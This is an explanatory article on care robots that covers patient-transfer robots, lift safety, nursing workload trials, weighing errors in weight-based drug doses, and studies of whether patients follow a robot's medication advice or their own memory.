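A force limit only stops a robot, but a robot can also use the force on the patient to adjust its movement as it goes. Hebei University of Technology in China's piggyback transfer robot carries a patient who leans forward on a chest pad, much as one person carries another on their back. Supports hold the armpits, and the patient's feet rest on a pedal. Three electric cylinders raise the pad, move it back and forth, and tilt it. When six men tried the robot, tilting the pad changed the force on their chests more than shifting it did, so the designers concentrated on the tilt.

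*Motion Analysis and Tactile-Based Impedance Control of the Chest Holder* explains the method. Impedance control makes a machine yield to a push as if it were a mass attached to a spring and a damper, which resists fast movement like the closer on a door. Air sacs on the pad measure the pressure *P* on the chest. The software compares this with *P*ref, the pressure at which that person felt comfortable in earlier trials. The difference determines a correction, *x*, which the software adds to the planned extension of the cylinder that tilts the pad:

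*P* − *P*ref = *M* × (acceleration of *x*) + *B* × (speed of *x*) + *K* × *x*

*M*, *B* and *K* are software settings. *M* acts as a mass and makes the correction slower to start, *B* damps it, and *K* acts as the spring's stiffness. If the pressure difference stays constant, the pad eventually stops moving, the first two terms become zero, and *x* = (*P* − *P*ref) / *K*. Doubling *K* would halve the correction, so the pad would feel stiffer.

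The researchers used values of 0.001 for *M*, 0.5 for *B* and 4 for *K*. The printed units do not fit the equation, since *K* should be a pressure per unit of length and the paper gives kilopascals per second squared. If time is measured in seconds, however, the response speed can still be calculated, because it does not depend on the missing unit of length. *M* is small enough to ignore, so the correction is 63% complete after about *B*/*K* = 0.125 seconds and 95% complete after just under 0.4 seconds, without overshooting. That would be fast enough to follow a patient who shifts his weight, though the real cylinders may respond more slowly than calculated.

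The paper has a more serious inconsistency about which way the robot should tilt the pad. In its force model, the pad's share of the trunk's weight depends on the cosine of the angle between the pad and the ground. The share is 50% at 60 degrees and 87% at 30 degrees, so a flatter pad carries more. Yet the stated rule is to reduce the angle when the force on the chest is excessive, which would increase that force. In the worked example, with a 60 kg volunteer, the robot reduced the angle and the force on the chest rose, which would correct a force that was too low, not one that was too high. The mistake may be only in the text, but a robot that followed the rule would press harder on a chest already under too much pressure. Engineers can test for this before any patient uses the robot by pressing on the pad and watching which way it tilts.

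Ten healthy volunteers weighing 54 to 81 kg tried the robot with and without the correction, and all ten rated the corrected movement better. It shifted weight from their armpits to the chest pad, and the chest is less sensitive than the armpits. For a patient who is short of breath, the extra pressure on the chest could outweigh the relief to the armpits, so the carer would have to watch the patient's breathing closely. The method also depends on people saying which pressure is comfortable. A patient who cannot speak or answer reliably would be carried at a setting guessed by someone else.

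### When stopping is not safe

The piggyback robot, like any lift, can hurt a patient by stopping at the wrong moment. When the man hangs in a sling, his weight presses on his thighs and back, and he cannot shift to relieve it. Letting go would be far worse, because a person who falls 40 cm hits the bed in less than 0.3 seconds, before a carer could intervene.

If the power fails, the lift must first hold the load automatically, with a brake that springs shut when the current stops or a valve that traps the hydraulic fluid. The carer then needs a way to lower the patient slowly without mains power, motor or software. Hydraulic lifts work well for this because the patient's weight can push the fluid back through a narrow opening. At 3 cm per second, a 40 cm descent takes about 13 seconds. An electric lift needs a mechanical release instead. A backup battery helps in a power cut, but not if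 the motor or its controller has failed.

Patients can cause stops too. In Munich, one patient triggered the robot's maximum-force shutdown while lying on a bed, so the shutdown did not leave the patient hanging. A frightened man who pushed against a lift in the same way could be left hanging in the air, probably more frightened than before. The right response to a stop therefore depends on where the patient is.

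| Position when the robot stops | Danger of staying there | What the carer should be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Straps tight, body still on the mattress | Straps press or pinch | Slacken the straps |
| Hanging above the bed | Pressure, poor breathing, panic | Lower him onto the bed without power |
| Between bed and chair | The same, with no surface underneath | Roll the lift back over the bed by hand, then lower him |
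| Just above the chair | He may slide off the front of the seat | Lower him if his hips are over the seat; otherwise return to the bed |
| On his side against a robot arm | He may roll if the arm gives way | Support him by hand, release the arm and ease him onto his back |

A carer can do any of this alone only if the release is within reach of the patient. A lift that locks its wheels when the power fails also needs a way to free them. A safe release is harder to provide on robots that carry people in their arms, because releasing one joint at a time could tip the patient out.

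### What happened in the Munich units

The Munich trial is the closest of these studies to ordinary clinical work, though its patients differed from most nursing home residents. Of 525 people treated in the two units during recruitment, 32 were eligible, 23 joined and 16 used the robot. Of the other seven who joined, one withdrew consent, and six were too unstable or needed a machine to oxygenate their blood. Warmbein and colleagues admitted only people having planned surgery, who could consent beforehand, and excluded anyone already bedridden, chronically ventilated or very frail, so the trial cannot show how the robot would suit people who have been in bed for months.

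The researchers recorded two cases of pain and no serious harm. In one case, the nurse gave pain medicine and the patient agreed to finish the session, and in the other the session ended. There were also twelve errors: ten incorrect uses of the device, one lapse in monitoring the workplace and one faulty software update.

The paper gives the rate of adverse events as 1.8% and compares it with 2.6% for conventional methods in an earlier study, but two cases in 90 sessions is 2.2%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3% to 8%, so the comparison is of very little use. The twelve errors, roughly one for every seven or eight sessions, are more informative. They happened even though members of the research team were present to help. None injured anyone, but a trapped infusion line could if nobody noticed it.

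On average, 1.9 nurses took part in each session, just meeting the target of fewer than two. But a nurse in these units usually had two patients, rarely in the same room, so another nurse had to check on the second patient during the session. Nurses sometimes went back to conventional exercise because it was quicker.

### Time, strain and confidence

In *Can Mobilising Specialists be Relieved by a Robotic System*, Mehler-Klamt, Köstler and colleagues (2025) observed nurses in 35 conventional mobilisation sessions, in which patients sat, stood or walked, and in 55 sessions with the robot. Conventional sessions took 17.9 minutes on average, and robot sessions took 46.9. Part of the difference came from the exercise, which the robot's schedule set at 20 minutes. But preparation and clearing up also took longer, at about 27 minutes with the robot and 7.5 without it.

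The comparison should also include the number of nurses. If every nurse stayed for the whole session, and "three or more" nurses means three, a conventional session took about 31 minutes of nursing time and a robot session about 93. Nine later sessions with experienced users still averaged 46.3 minutes, although a single nurse managed seven of them. Practice seems to have reduced the number of nurses needed but not the length of the sessions.

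Patients in the robot sessions had more drains and catheters than those in the conventional sessions, and more of them were receiving sedation and pain relief (60% against 11%). The robot may therefore have allowed nurses to exercise patients they would otherwise have left in bed, which is a better argument for buying it than saving time.

Results for the nurses' posture were mixed. They raised their shoulders in 33% of robot sessions, compared with 69% of conventional ones, but bent their lower backs about as often. Psychological stress hardly differed, at 3.4 out of 10 with the robot and 3.1 without. Nurses who rated a robot session as more feasible also tended to report less stress, with a rank correlation of −0.44, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. Mehler-Klamt and colleagues reasonably interpret this as an effect of confidence, but an easy patient would also make a session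 feel both more feasible and less stressful.

In the AdaMeKoR test, Behrens and Kowalski had 21 registered nurses sit a 40 kg patient simulator on the edge of the bed, three times by hand and then three times with the robot. With the robot, activity in the nurses' back muscles during the final raise to sitting was 24% lower on the left and 8% lower on the right. Movement trainers who watched the videos also judged the robot-assisted work to be lighter. However, the nurses rated their total workload higher with the robot, at 21.2 out of 60 against 16.4, and rated time pressure twice as high.

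Both results can be right, because a movement can be easier on the back but harder to coordinate. The muscle figures come from only 15 of the nurses, after the researchers removed trials in which nurse and robot had not worked together well enough, so they apply only when the cooperation succeeds. The simulator also weighed less than most adults. The researchers point out that the robot could have supplied more force, so the relief might be greater with a heavier patient, but that remains to be tested.

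The Oldenburg arm, which holds a patient on one side, improved the bedside nurses' posture score by about 12%, with the most benefit to their shoulders and lower backs. Washing the back took longer with the arm (4 minutes 39 seconds, compared with 2 minutes 29 seconds without it) because the nurses had to agree where the arm should go and wait for it to move. They had only just learned to use it and might have become faster with practice. Even then, the arm would still require a second nurse, who sits at a screen instead of standing by the bed.

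A manager introducing one of these robots should leave more time in the rota for each session, at least at first. The studies give some evidence that the robots reduce strain on carers' backs and shoulders, but little that they let a home manage with fewer staff.

### Weighing and weight-based doses

To weigh a patient during a lift, the carer first hangs up the empty sling, with any sheet or pad that will be lifted with the patient, and sets the display to zero. After lifting the patient, the carer checks that the patient is not touching the bed and that nobody is holding the sling, then waits for a steady reading. Afterwards, the carer hangs up the same items without the patient to check that the display returns to zero.

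Weighing patients matters because the doses of many drugs depend on body weight. In *Design and Development of Smart Weight Measurement, Lateral Turning and Transfer Bedding*, Shafi, Farooq and colleagues (2022) describe a frame that lifts, weighs and turns unconscious patients. They warn that an inaccurate dose can do significant harm when a drug has a narrow therapeutic index, meaning that its effective dose is close to its harmful one.

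Suppose the man weighs 60 kg and needs 2 mg of a drug per kilogram of body weight, so his correct dose is 120 mg. If the carer forgets to set the display to zero, the reading includes 3 kg of sling and bedding. His weight is then recorded as 63 kg and his dose becomes 126 mg, which is 5% too high. The same 3 kg error would make the dose for a 40 kg patient 7.5% too high.

This mistake is hard to spot because 63 kg is a believable weight for him. It could also mislead whoever is monitoring his fluids. Shafi and colleagues cite research in intensive care that treated a change of more than 5% as a sign of fluid build-up, and the bedding alone brings him to that threshold. If another carer zeroes the scale correctly the following week, he will appear to have lost 3 kg. Hanging up the empty sling afterwards reveals the error, because the display shows 3 kg instead of zero. Comparing the result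 with last week's weight might prompt a second weighing, but the carer could just as easily mistake the difference for a real gain.

Mixing up units causes a much larger dosing error. The man weighs 132 pounds (60 kg). If the scale displays pounds and someone enters 132 as kilograms, his dose becomes 264 mg, or 2.2 times the correct amount. The opposite mistake, reading 60 kg as 60 pounds, would give him less than half his dose. The empty-sling check cannot catch either error, since zero looks the same in both units. A 20 kg test weight would show which unit the scale is using, because the display would read 44 if it were set to pounds.

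Comparing the new figure with the previous one also works well here, because nobody's weight more than doubles in a week. On admission there may be no earlier weight, but the carer can look at the patient. If he is 1.70 m tall, a reading of 132 kg would give him a body mass index of about 46, when his real one is about 21. But the pharmacist or program that calculates the dose may never see him, so the carer has to catch the error at the bedside. A scale that displays only kilograms prevents most of these mistakes. Pounds are still common in this equipment, and Shafi and colleagues give their frame's capacity as both 600 pounds and 270 kg.

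Staff estimate some patients' weight because the patients are too ill to stand or because weighing them takes too long. InnoScot Health's *Revolutionary approach to weighing patients* describes a transfer board with a built-in scale, which weighs a patient as staff move them onto a bed. InnoScot helped to develop the board, so a buyer should check InnoScot's claims about its speed independently. But weighing people during a transfer they need anyway makes sense, and a lifting robot with load sensors could do the same every day.

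If the robot sends each reading straight to the patient's record, it may include the weight of the sling every time. Before anyone changes a dose based on a new weight, the carer should confirm the number, the unit and what was hanging on the scale.

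## Testing whether patients question a robot about their medicine

A carer who doubts the weight on a display can check it with an empty sling, but a patient alone with a robot that tells him which tablets to take may have only his memory to check it against. Researchers have begun to test whether people believe the robot or their own memory, so far mostly with healthy volunteers and pretend medicine.

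### Four o'clock or five

The most direct test comes from Uppsala University in Sweden. In *Who Should I Believe?*, Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025) showed 176 online participants a video of a family healthcare robot, filmed from the user's point of view. The robot was a Furhat, a talking head with an animated face. In the video, the user comes home from a mindfulness class and asks the robot to log it. The robot logs it, then says that it is 4 pm and time for the user's medication. The user remembers the medication being due at 5 pm. Participants imagined being the user and chose whether and when to take the medicine.

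The researchers varied the robot's transparency and sociability across four versions of the video, and each participant saw one. When the user questioned the time, the transparent robot explained it and said the latest schedule came from an iPad on the family's shared account. The less transparent robot stated the time without explaining it. The sociable robot greeted the user, recalled earlier conversations, spoke sympathetically and gestured, while the less sociable one gave only the health information.

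More people chose the robot's time (113) than the other time (53). One person would have skipped the dose, and nine gave another answer. Of the 166 who picked one of the two times, 68% followed the robot.

Neither feature made a significant difference to that choice. Of those who saw the transparent robot, 63% followed it, compared with 73% of those who saw the other, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 18% of the time. Of those who saw the sociable robot, 74% followed it, compared with 62% for the less sociable one. Wang and colleagues infer that neither feature affected people's decisions, but their data cannot support that conclusion. With 83 people in each group, the true effect of transparency could plausibly range from a 25-point fall in the share who follow the robot to a small rise.

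Transparency did change how people explained the mismatch. After the unexplained version, half blamed the user, usually for misremembering, and only 5% thought that somebody else had changed the robot's information. After the transparent version, 22% blamed the user and 35% thought that somebody else had changed the information. The robot in that version had just mentioned the shared family account, so many participants were probably repeating what they had heard. If it had traced the change to a doctor's office, they might well have guessed differently.

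People's choices varied with the explanation they thought most likely:

| Most likely explanation | People who gave it | Of these, followed the robot |
|---|---|---|
| The user misremembered or made another mistake | 63 | 55 (87%) |
| The robot was faulty or had wrong information | 35 | 16 (46%) |
| Someone else had changed the information | 35 | 12 (34%) |
| The clocks or the time zone had changed | 16 | 10 (63%) |

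### When following the robot is reasonable

Wang and colleagues interpret these choices as a tendency to overtrust. Their statistical test compared the 68% with 50%, the share they would expect if people had no preference between robot and memory. But 50% doesn't measure how reliable the robot or memory is, and if the robot is nearly always right, 68% may be too low.

Suppose the robot is wrong about 1% of doses and the patient's memory about 10%, and that an error by one makes an error by the other no more likely. These rates are assumptions, not measurements. In 1,000 doses:

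- memory is wrong and the robot right 1,000 × 0.10 × 0.99 = 99 times;
- the robot is wrong and memory right 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.90 = 9 times.

In 108 cases, either the robot or the patient's memory is wrong, but not both. The patient's memory is wrong in 99 of these, or 92%, so a patient who knows only that he and the robot disagree should expect the robot to be right.

For a robot with error rate *r* and a memory with error rate *m*, the general form is:

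chance that the robot is right = *m*(1 − *r*) / [*m*(1 − *r*) + *r*(1 − *m*)]

When the robot and the patient disagree, the robot is more likely to be right if the patient's error rate, *m*, is larger than the robot's, *r*. The advice therefore reverses once the robot makes more mistakes than the patient. If the two rates were swapped, the robot would be right in only 8% of disagreements.

A patient may need to follow the robot on one question and doubt it on another. The bedside robot in the earlier example announced the right hour 999 times in 1,000 but picked the right box only 950 times. Suppose its user misremembers the hour 10% of the time but recognises his own box 98% of the time. The robot would then be right in 99% of their disagreements about the hour but only 28% of those about the box.

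Information about the robot can also change who is more likely to be right. If one in five schedule entries edited through the family account were wrong, a robot using such an entry would be right in only 31% of its disagreements with the same patient, whose memory is wrong 10% of the time. On that assumption, the transparent robot's explanation in Uppsala gave its user a good reason to wait, but most people who heard it still chose 4 pm.

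The calculation also depends on the patient's and the robot's errors being independent. If the patient typed the schedule into the robot from memory, the robot would repeat any mistake the patient made, and no disagreement between them would alert anyone to it.

The study's best evidence of overtrust is therefore the 28 people who blamed the robot, or somebody who had changed its settings, and followed it anyway. Some of them may have had good reasons. They named the explanation they thought most likely, but they may not have been sure of it. A partner might have changed the time after a call from the doctor, in which case the robot would be right. Others may have thought that an hour made no difference.

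### An hour early or a double dose

An hour makes little difference for many drugs, but waiting until five is safer than taking a tablet at four, which can't be undone, because it leaves an hour to read the label or ring the pharmacy. The questionnaire listed 4 pm, 5 pm, not taking the medicine and "other", but not checking first.

Now suppose the robot tells a patient to take his tablet, but he remembers already taking it. With the same assumed error rates, following the robot gives him a double dose in 9 of the 108 disagreements, and ignoring it makes him miss a dose in the other 99. Following the robot does less harm on average only if a double dose is less than 11 times as bad as a missed one (99 ÷ 9).

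Whether a double dose or a missed dose is more dangerous depends on the drug. A double dose of insulin or a strong opioid can kill, while missing one dose is usually less dangerous. Missing a dose of an epilepsy drug, however, may bring on a seizure. Patients cannot be expected to weigh these risks at the bedside, and they rarely need to, because looking in the pill organiser often shows in under a minute whether the dose was taken. If a patient cannot open the organiser or see into it, someone else has to look. The check is worth making whenever an error could be severe, even if the robot is very likely to be right.

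### Following a robot after it has failed

Two older experiments made overtrust a familiar subject in robotics. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Robinette, Li and colleagues staged an emergency in which a robot offered to guide people out. All 26 participants followed it, although half had watched it navigate badly a few minutes earlier. In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (2015), Salem, Lakatos and colleagues had a home robot make unusual requests. People rated it less trustworthy when it malfunctioned, but the malfunctions had little effect on whether they did what it asked. Being able to undo the result mattered more.

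Neither experiment involved medicine, and a person in a smoky corridor has less time to think than one holding a pill. Later work with older people is closer to bedside care. In *Friendly but Faulty*, Giorgi, Tirotto and colleagues (2022) seated 17 people, most of them over 60, in front of a small humanoid robot and two labelled cups of pills. The researchers had told them that the blue pill was a daytime supplement and the red one a night-time supplement, and that they must not swallow either. With ten participants, the robot announced the daytime supplement but pointed to the red pill. It asked whether that was clear, then apologised and corrected itself.

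These ten rated their trust at 3.12 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.67 among the seven who saw no error. With such small groups, the difference could easily be due to chance. The robot behaved warmly towards some participants, offering a handshake and expressing more remorse, but after an error participants trusted the warm and cold versions almost equally (3.12 and 3.11).

The robot corrected itself before anyone had to act, so people rated a robot that had already admitted its mistake. A robot with a wrong schedule in its memory would not detect the error. Giorgi and colleagues did not test whether people would have picked up the red pill without the correction.

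### What older people and patients have shown so far

The Uppsala participants were 41 years old on average. They watched a video and took no medicine, so their health was not at stake. The memory was a character's rather than their own, so they could not judge how sure they were of it. The study's questions are useful, but its percentages are weak evidence of how an 83-year-old on eight drugs would respond.

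People of about that age took part in a feeding experiment at a facility for independent older adults near Pittsburgh. In *Do Mistakes Matter?*, Wald, Puthuveetil and Erickson (2024) had a robot arm feed nine of them (median age 83) and ten younger adults (median age 26). The first three attempts went well. During the next six, the robot made three planned errors, such as scooping up no food, tilting the spoon out of reach or flinging food at the person. Participants rated the robot after every third attempt.

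The younger adults' ratings fell once the errors began and stayed down, while the older adults' ratings did not change significantly. Wald and colleagues found no significant difference when they compared the changes in the two groups directly, so the results do not show that older people are more forgiving. Half the younger adults had also worked with robots before and none of the older ones had, so any difference may be due to experience rather than age.

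The interviews afterwards are more worrying, because they suggest that patients may not report a robot's mistakes. The researchers asked whether the robot had performed as expected. Eight of the nine younger adults with usable recordings mentioned an error by the feeding robot, but only four of the nine older adults did. Some of the other five may have noticed an error and been too polite to mention it, but a carer who relied on their reports would still not know about it.

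Older participants also judged the robot largely on other grounds. Of their comments about using or buying it, 83% concerned matters such as cost, acceptance or the loss of human contact. In *Older Adults' Perceptions of Supporting Factors of Trust*, another group of older people, who already received care, described what would help them trust a robot with bathing, transfers and medication. They mentioned skill and reliability, but also benevolence, companionship and the robot's material. People could therefore trust a soft, friendly robot with their tablets more than its accuracy justifies.

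The younger group in Wald and colleagues' study also had a robot wipe shaving cream off their lower legs. Their trust fell when this robot began to make errors, then returned almost to its starting level while the errors continued. The reason is unclear, but if patients in a home regain their trust after a week of errors, the robot has not necessarily improved.

In *A GPT-reinforced social robot for patient communication*, van 't Klooster, Capasso and colleagues (2026) tested a Furhat robot with 21 osteoarthritis patients at a hospital rheumatology clinic in Enschede, the Netherlands. Patients asked the robot questions, and a language model looked up the answers on websites the department had approved. The patients, aged 43 to 77, scored the experience at 2.13 on a scale from −3 to 3, and seven health professionals scored it at 1.89. Both groups were mildly positive about the robot's accuracy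 and trustworthiness.

This was a reasonable first study of whether patients would accept the robot, but it had no comparison group. The researchers did not test what patients had learned or have the robot give deliberately wrong answers. They limited the robot to approved sources to prevent the model from inventing information. Patients could have given the robot the same scores even if they could not recognise a mistake.

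There is even less evidence about people with dementia, who may be the least able to check. Two searches of PubMed, a database of medical research, found no experiment on whether they follow a robot's wrong advice about medicine. Some studies exclude those at greatest risk. *Evaluating the User Experience and Usability of the MINI Robot* describes a test with five people who had mild dementia and five with mild cognitive impairment. All ten had to be able to make decisions, so the results cannot show what happens when people have lost that ability.

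None of these studies could have recorded a medication injury, because no participant took a real dose on a robot's instructions. Incident reports from homes and hospitals would be a better source of evidence on such injuries.

### Distrust and refusal

A patient who never believes the robot is also at risk. With the error rates assumed above, the patient's memory would be wrong 100 times in 1,000 doses and the robot 10 times. At four doses a day, a patient who always relied on his memory would make a mistake every two or three days, compared with about every 25 days if he always followed the robot.

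Fear may be a better warning sign than low trust. *Between Fear and Trust* (Zafrani, 2022) surveyed 384 older adults about a robot exercise coach called Gymmy and then studied 19 people who used it at home. In the survey, fear of the technology influenced how people rated the robot much more than trust did. The home users divided into "Fans", who enjoyed and trusted it, and "Skeptics", who disliked it. Only the Skeptics had expressed fear before the trial began.

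An exercise coach is easier to do without than a medication reminder, and 19 volunteers are too few to predict how a particular patient will react. Still, a carer can easily ask about fear before the robot arrives, and would want to know about it before leaving a patient alone with the robot. An 83-year-old woman in Giorgi and colleagues' experiment said that the robot intimidated her and seemed irrelevant to how she made decisions.

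Patients' attitudes to technology vary too much for a home to guess them from age. *Mapping ethical issues in the use of smart home health technologies*, a systematic review, found that older people and carers often trusted technology less than human care. It also found studies in which older people considered the technology safer and more reliable than humans.

Some patients disregard a robot without distrusting it. *Conversational System as Assistant Tool in Reminiscence Therapy* summarises a study of ED, a mobile robot that talked ten people with Alzheimer's disease through everyday tasks. Those who were very confused were likely to ignore the robot when it tried to help. A patient who ignores a correct prompt might later follow a wrong one, so carers cannot assume that patients who ignore the robot are safe from its mistakes.

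When a patient refuses a tablet from a robot, the carer needs to find out whether he dislikes the robot but would take the tablet from a person, or does not want the drug at all. *How to respond to resistiveness towards assistive technologies among persons with dementia* argues that care staff should avoid deceiving or coercing people into accepting a robot, because more help from staff is a better alternative. This is sound advice for medication, but it assumes that the home has enough staff.

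### Planting a harmless mistake

A home can test a patient's reliance on the robot by having it make a mistake that cannot hurt him. Giorgi and colleagues' labelled cups are a good starting point. The carer sets out two empty boxes marked "afternoon" and "evening" in large letters. When the robot names a box, the patient picks one and hands it to the carer. Over two weeks the robot gives ten prompts, eight correct and two naming the wrong box for the time of day. It does not correct itself until he has handed over a box.

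Before using the robot, the carer should ask the patient which box is for the afternoon. If he cannot answer, his response to a wrong prompt from the robot will not show whether he trusts it. Having a carer name the wrong box once also helps. A patient who accepts that as readily as the robot's mistake may defer to everyone, in which case replacing the robot with a person would not solve the problem.

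Real medicines should be out of reach, and the test should take place well before or after any real dose. The carer stays in the room, corrects each planted mistake as soon as the patient has acted, and stops the test if the patient becomes upset.

The correct prompts matter as much as the wrong ones. A patient who follows all eight correct prompts and questions both wrong ones is relying on the robot appropriately. One who follows all ten is accepting whatever the robot says. A patient who questions both wrong prompts but follows only three of the correct ones may well miss doses.

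Two wrong prompts give only weak evidence about one patient, because someone who questions only half of all mistakes would still catch both a quarter of the time. Combining results across patients helps the home judge the robot, but it takes many tests. Even if 20 patients each caught one planted mistake, patients could plausibly miss as many as 14% of such mistakes overall.

| What to record | Why |
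|---|---|
| The robot's exact words, and whether it repeated them | A patient may question one prompt and give in to the next |
| What he did, and how long he took | Reaching for the box at once is different from reading the label first |
| Whether he asked the robot or called a carer | With real medicine, these are the actions that would protect him |
| His reason, in his own words | He may have noticed the mistake and thought it unimportant |
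| Pain, sedation, time of day and who was present | He may check in the morning but not when tired or alone |

*Optimizing Technology-Based Prompts for Supporting People Living With Dementia* describes a practical way to collect such records, using a tablet instead of a robot. Over nine sessions, people with dementia worked through 45 prompts for everyday tasks. The care partner let them respond without help and then marked whether each prompt was useful, while the tablet recorded video and sound. In a test with planted mistakes, the care partner would also need to mark which prompts were wrong, because a patient who completes a wrong one has failed to question it.

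Rating a patient's reactions on video still takes judgement, and it is harder to agree on whether he looked doubtful than on which box he picked up. Two people who independently rated how Giorgi and colleagues' participants had reacted to the error reached only moderate agreement.

### What a questionnaire misses

A trust questionnaire is much quicker than this test, but it measures something different. Wang and colleagues asked participants to rate the robot's reliability and competence from 0 to 7. Those who followed the robot rated it 4.68 on average, and those who kept to the remembered time rated it 4.25, which was not a significant difference. The ratings could not have reliably identified who would take the medicine at four.

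Patients' answers also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In the hospital survey reported in *An Assessment of an Inpatient Robotic Nurse Assistant*, 89% of patients trusted the use of the robot in the wards, but only 50% trusted it to work without nurses stepping in. A maker could truthfully quote the higher figure, but the lower one is more relevant to a patient who will be alone with the robot at night.

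When patients have dementia, caregivers may supply some of the answers. In *Cultural Feasibility of Conversational Robots for Dementia Care in India*, 11 people with dementia and 11 caregivers completed a questionnaire about talking robots. The caregivers based their answers on what they had observed and how they imagined the robots in their own care setting. Their views are useful, but a caregiver's confidence in a robot does not show whether the patient will question it.

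*Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (2026), a study of a prototype medication aid, relied mainly on questionnaires, interviews and observation notes. Its limitations section recommends adding behavioural logs so that researchers can compare the trust people report with what they do. A robot's log can show that a patient opened the right drawer at four, but it may not show whether he read the label or whether his wife told him to open the drawer, so someone also has to watch him.

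Questionnaires are still useful for finding out about fear, dislike and reasons for refusal. A home that uses both methods should pay particular attention to patients who call the robot unreliable but do whatever it tells them.

### Asking for consent to a deliberate mistake

A patient who knows which prompt is wrong cannot show how he would react unprepared. Wald and colleagues therefore did not mention the errors beforehand and explained them afterwards. Only two participants reported suspecting that the researchers had caused the errors on purpose.

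A care home can be more open by asking the patient to agree to two weeks in which the robot will sometimes make harmless mistakes on purpose, without telling him when. The warning will probably make him more alert than usual, so the result may overstate how often he questions the robot in daily life. That inaccuracy is worth accepting to get his agreement, especially since he will go on depending on the same staff after the test.

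A patient who cannot follow this explanation cannot agree to the test. A relative with legal authority may be able to consent for him, but staff would still be deceiving him about something he depends on. Explaining the mistake afterwards may not help much either. *Relational Autonomy, Dementia, and AI-Based Care Robots* points out that a person with dementia may not remember today's conversation with a robot tomorrow. He could also forget the explanation but remain uneasy about his tablets.

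It is better not to deceive this patient at all. The carer tells him that the robot is about to make a mistake and asks him to point it out. Spotting an error after a warning is easier than noticing and objecting to one unprepared, so success is only weak evidence that he would question the robot on his own. But if he misses the error even after the warning, the home cannot count on him to check the robot, and another person has to confirm his medicine.

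## Dividing medication work between robot, patient and carer

The person who confirms a patient's medicine does not have to do the rest of the medication work. There are eight steps between a doctor's decision and the entry in the patient's record, and machines are much better at some than at others.

| Step | What a machine can do now | Error that can enter | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
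| Prescribe | Warn about allergies, doses and interactions | Wrong drug or dose | Pharmacist; a patient who knows his usual drugs |
| Update the schedule | Receive changes from the prescribing system | The robot keeps the old dose, or someone types the wrong hour | Anyone who compares the robot's schedule with the prescription |
| Dispense | Pack and label single doses; release one compartment | Wrong tablet in the pack | Pharmacist or nurse who checks the packs |
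| Identify patient and drug | Scan barcodes, recognise faces | Right drug, wrong patient | Carer who knows both |
| Remind | Speak, play a sound, lead the patient to the bottle | Wrong hour, or a second prompt for the same dose | The patient, if he remembers; a carer |
| Hand over | Open a compartment or bring a container | Wrong container; tablet dropped in the bedding | A patient who recognises his tablets; a carer in the room |
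| See it swallowed | Film the patient | Tablet hidden in the cheek or saved for later | Only someone who watches him or the film |
| Record | Log each opening with the time | An entry for a dose nobody took | Carer who compares the log with the patient and the tablets left |

Several people have a chance to catch a wrong prescription. At the moment of swallowing there may be one witness, or none.

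### From the prescription to the packed dose

In December 2025 the emergency unit at Cardiff's University Hospital of Wales replaced paper drug charts with software that warns staff about allergies, incorrect doses and interactions. A ward nurse said that staff sometimes could not read a paper prescription and had to go back to the doctor, according to Nation.Cymru's *First A&E department rolls out digital prescribing in major upgrade* (2026). Marshall's *Digital systems in general practice could reduce medication errors* (2026) reports that digital tools can also reduce medication errors in general practice, especially when the systems are well connected. A bedside robot that is not connected to such a system will remind the patient to take whatever dose the prescriber entered, even if it is twice the right one.

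Linking machines to patient records matters just as much when a prescription changes. NaphCare, an American company that provides health care in prisons, links its records to its packing machines. If a doctor stops a drug while the pharmacy is filling the order, the system stops the order before it ships. *NaphCare Expands Robotic Pharmacy Solutions*, in Business News This Week, gives the company's own description and no error figures, but the design is right. If someone has to type in a home robot's schedule by hand, the robot may keep announcing a cancelled drug for weeks.

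Hospitals have started to build the same link on their wards. University Hospitals Coventry and Warwickshire connected its automated drug cabinets to the electronic patient record on 15 June 2026 (Digital Health, *Midlands trust launches digital medicines management system*). Staff can now select only active orders that have passed a clinical check, and barcode scanning helps them verify each medicine, according to UHCW NHS Trust's *New digital medicines system at UHCW set to save nurses time*. Nurses still do the medication round. The trust expects the system to reduce delayed and omitted doses but has not yet published measurements.

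In home care, pharmacies can pack tablets by machine into a roll of sachets, each holding the medicine for all or part of a day. Nurses interviewed for *Managing Multiple Medications and Their Packaging for Older People* receive each patient's roll every two weeks, check a sample and let assistant nurses deliver it. They consider this safer than filling boxes by hand. A sample check will usually catch a machine that packs the wrong tablet every time, but it is unlikely to catch a single error. At four sachets a day, a two-week roll has 56. If one is wrong, a nurse who opens five at random has about a 9% chance of finding it.

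### Where hospitals and homes draw the line

*Assist-As-Needed* (Gangaraju, Inaparthy and colleagues, 2025) describes a Pepper humanoid robot that leads a patient to medicine by driving to places where a pill bottle might be, searching with its camera and pointing to the bottle. The robot then talks the person through opening the bottle, taking the tablets and drinking water. The researchers designed it for people with dementia but first tested it on 12 healthy adults, who found the bottle in about 30 seconds when the robot led them and about 92 seconds when they searched by themselves with spoken hints on request. All of them searched by themselves first, so practice may explain part of the gain, although the researchers moved the bottle between searches. Pepper's software can recognise a pill bottle but not whose it is or what is inside.

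In the Marquis household in New Hampshire, the robot's programme for Brian includes medicine reminders, but the Los Angeles Times does not describe it choosing his tablets or handing them over. Its model can help read the small print on a prescription bottle that someone holds up to it. The robot also combines its cameras with sensors around the home to work out who is in the room. Brian's washing prompts start only once he has gone into the bathroom. Medicine reminders need the same care in a flat with two residents, because the wrong person could follow a prompt, causing a dosing error.

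Since April 2026, the Maugeri Hospital in Milan has been testing a robot called Alter-Ego on a ward for people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles. The robot can bring a bottle of water or guide a patient to treatment. Patients can also enter their pain level on its chest screen, which sends it to the nurses. An operator steered the robot remotely at first, and the developers planned to let it work autonomously from July. However, the neurologist Rachele Piras said that "no-one has considered directly delegating the administration of pills" to it, according to *‘Alter-Ego’*, an AFP story in The Straits Times.

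The story also mentions that nurses watch patients while handing out medicine and notice signs of physical or mental trouble. This is a strong reason for nurses to keep the task on an ALS ward, because the disease often weakens swallowing. A nurse who sees a patient cough on his water learns something more important than whether he took his tablet. Even if a robot handed out every tablet correctly, the ward would lose these observations unless it made time for them elsewhere.

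### Opening a compartment does not prove a dose

Most dispensers record that a compartment opened. In the Pepper experiment, participants completed the medication task by opening the cap of an empty bottle. That was a fair test of guidance, but a relative who reads "task complete" on a phone will assume the patient has swallowed the tablet.

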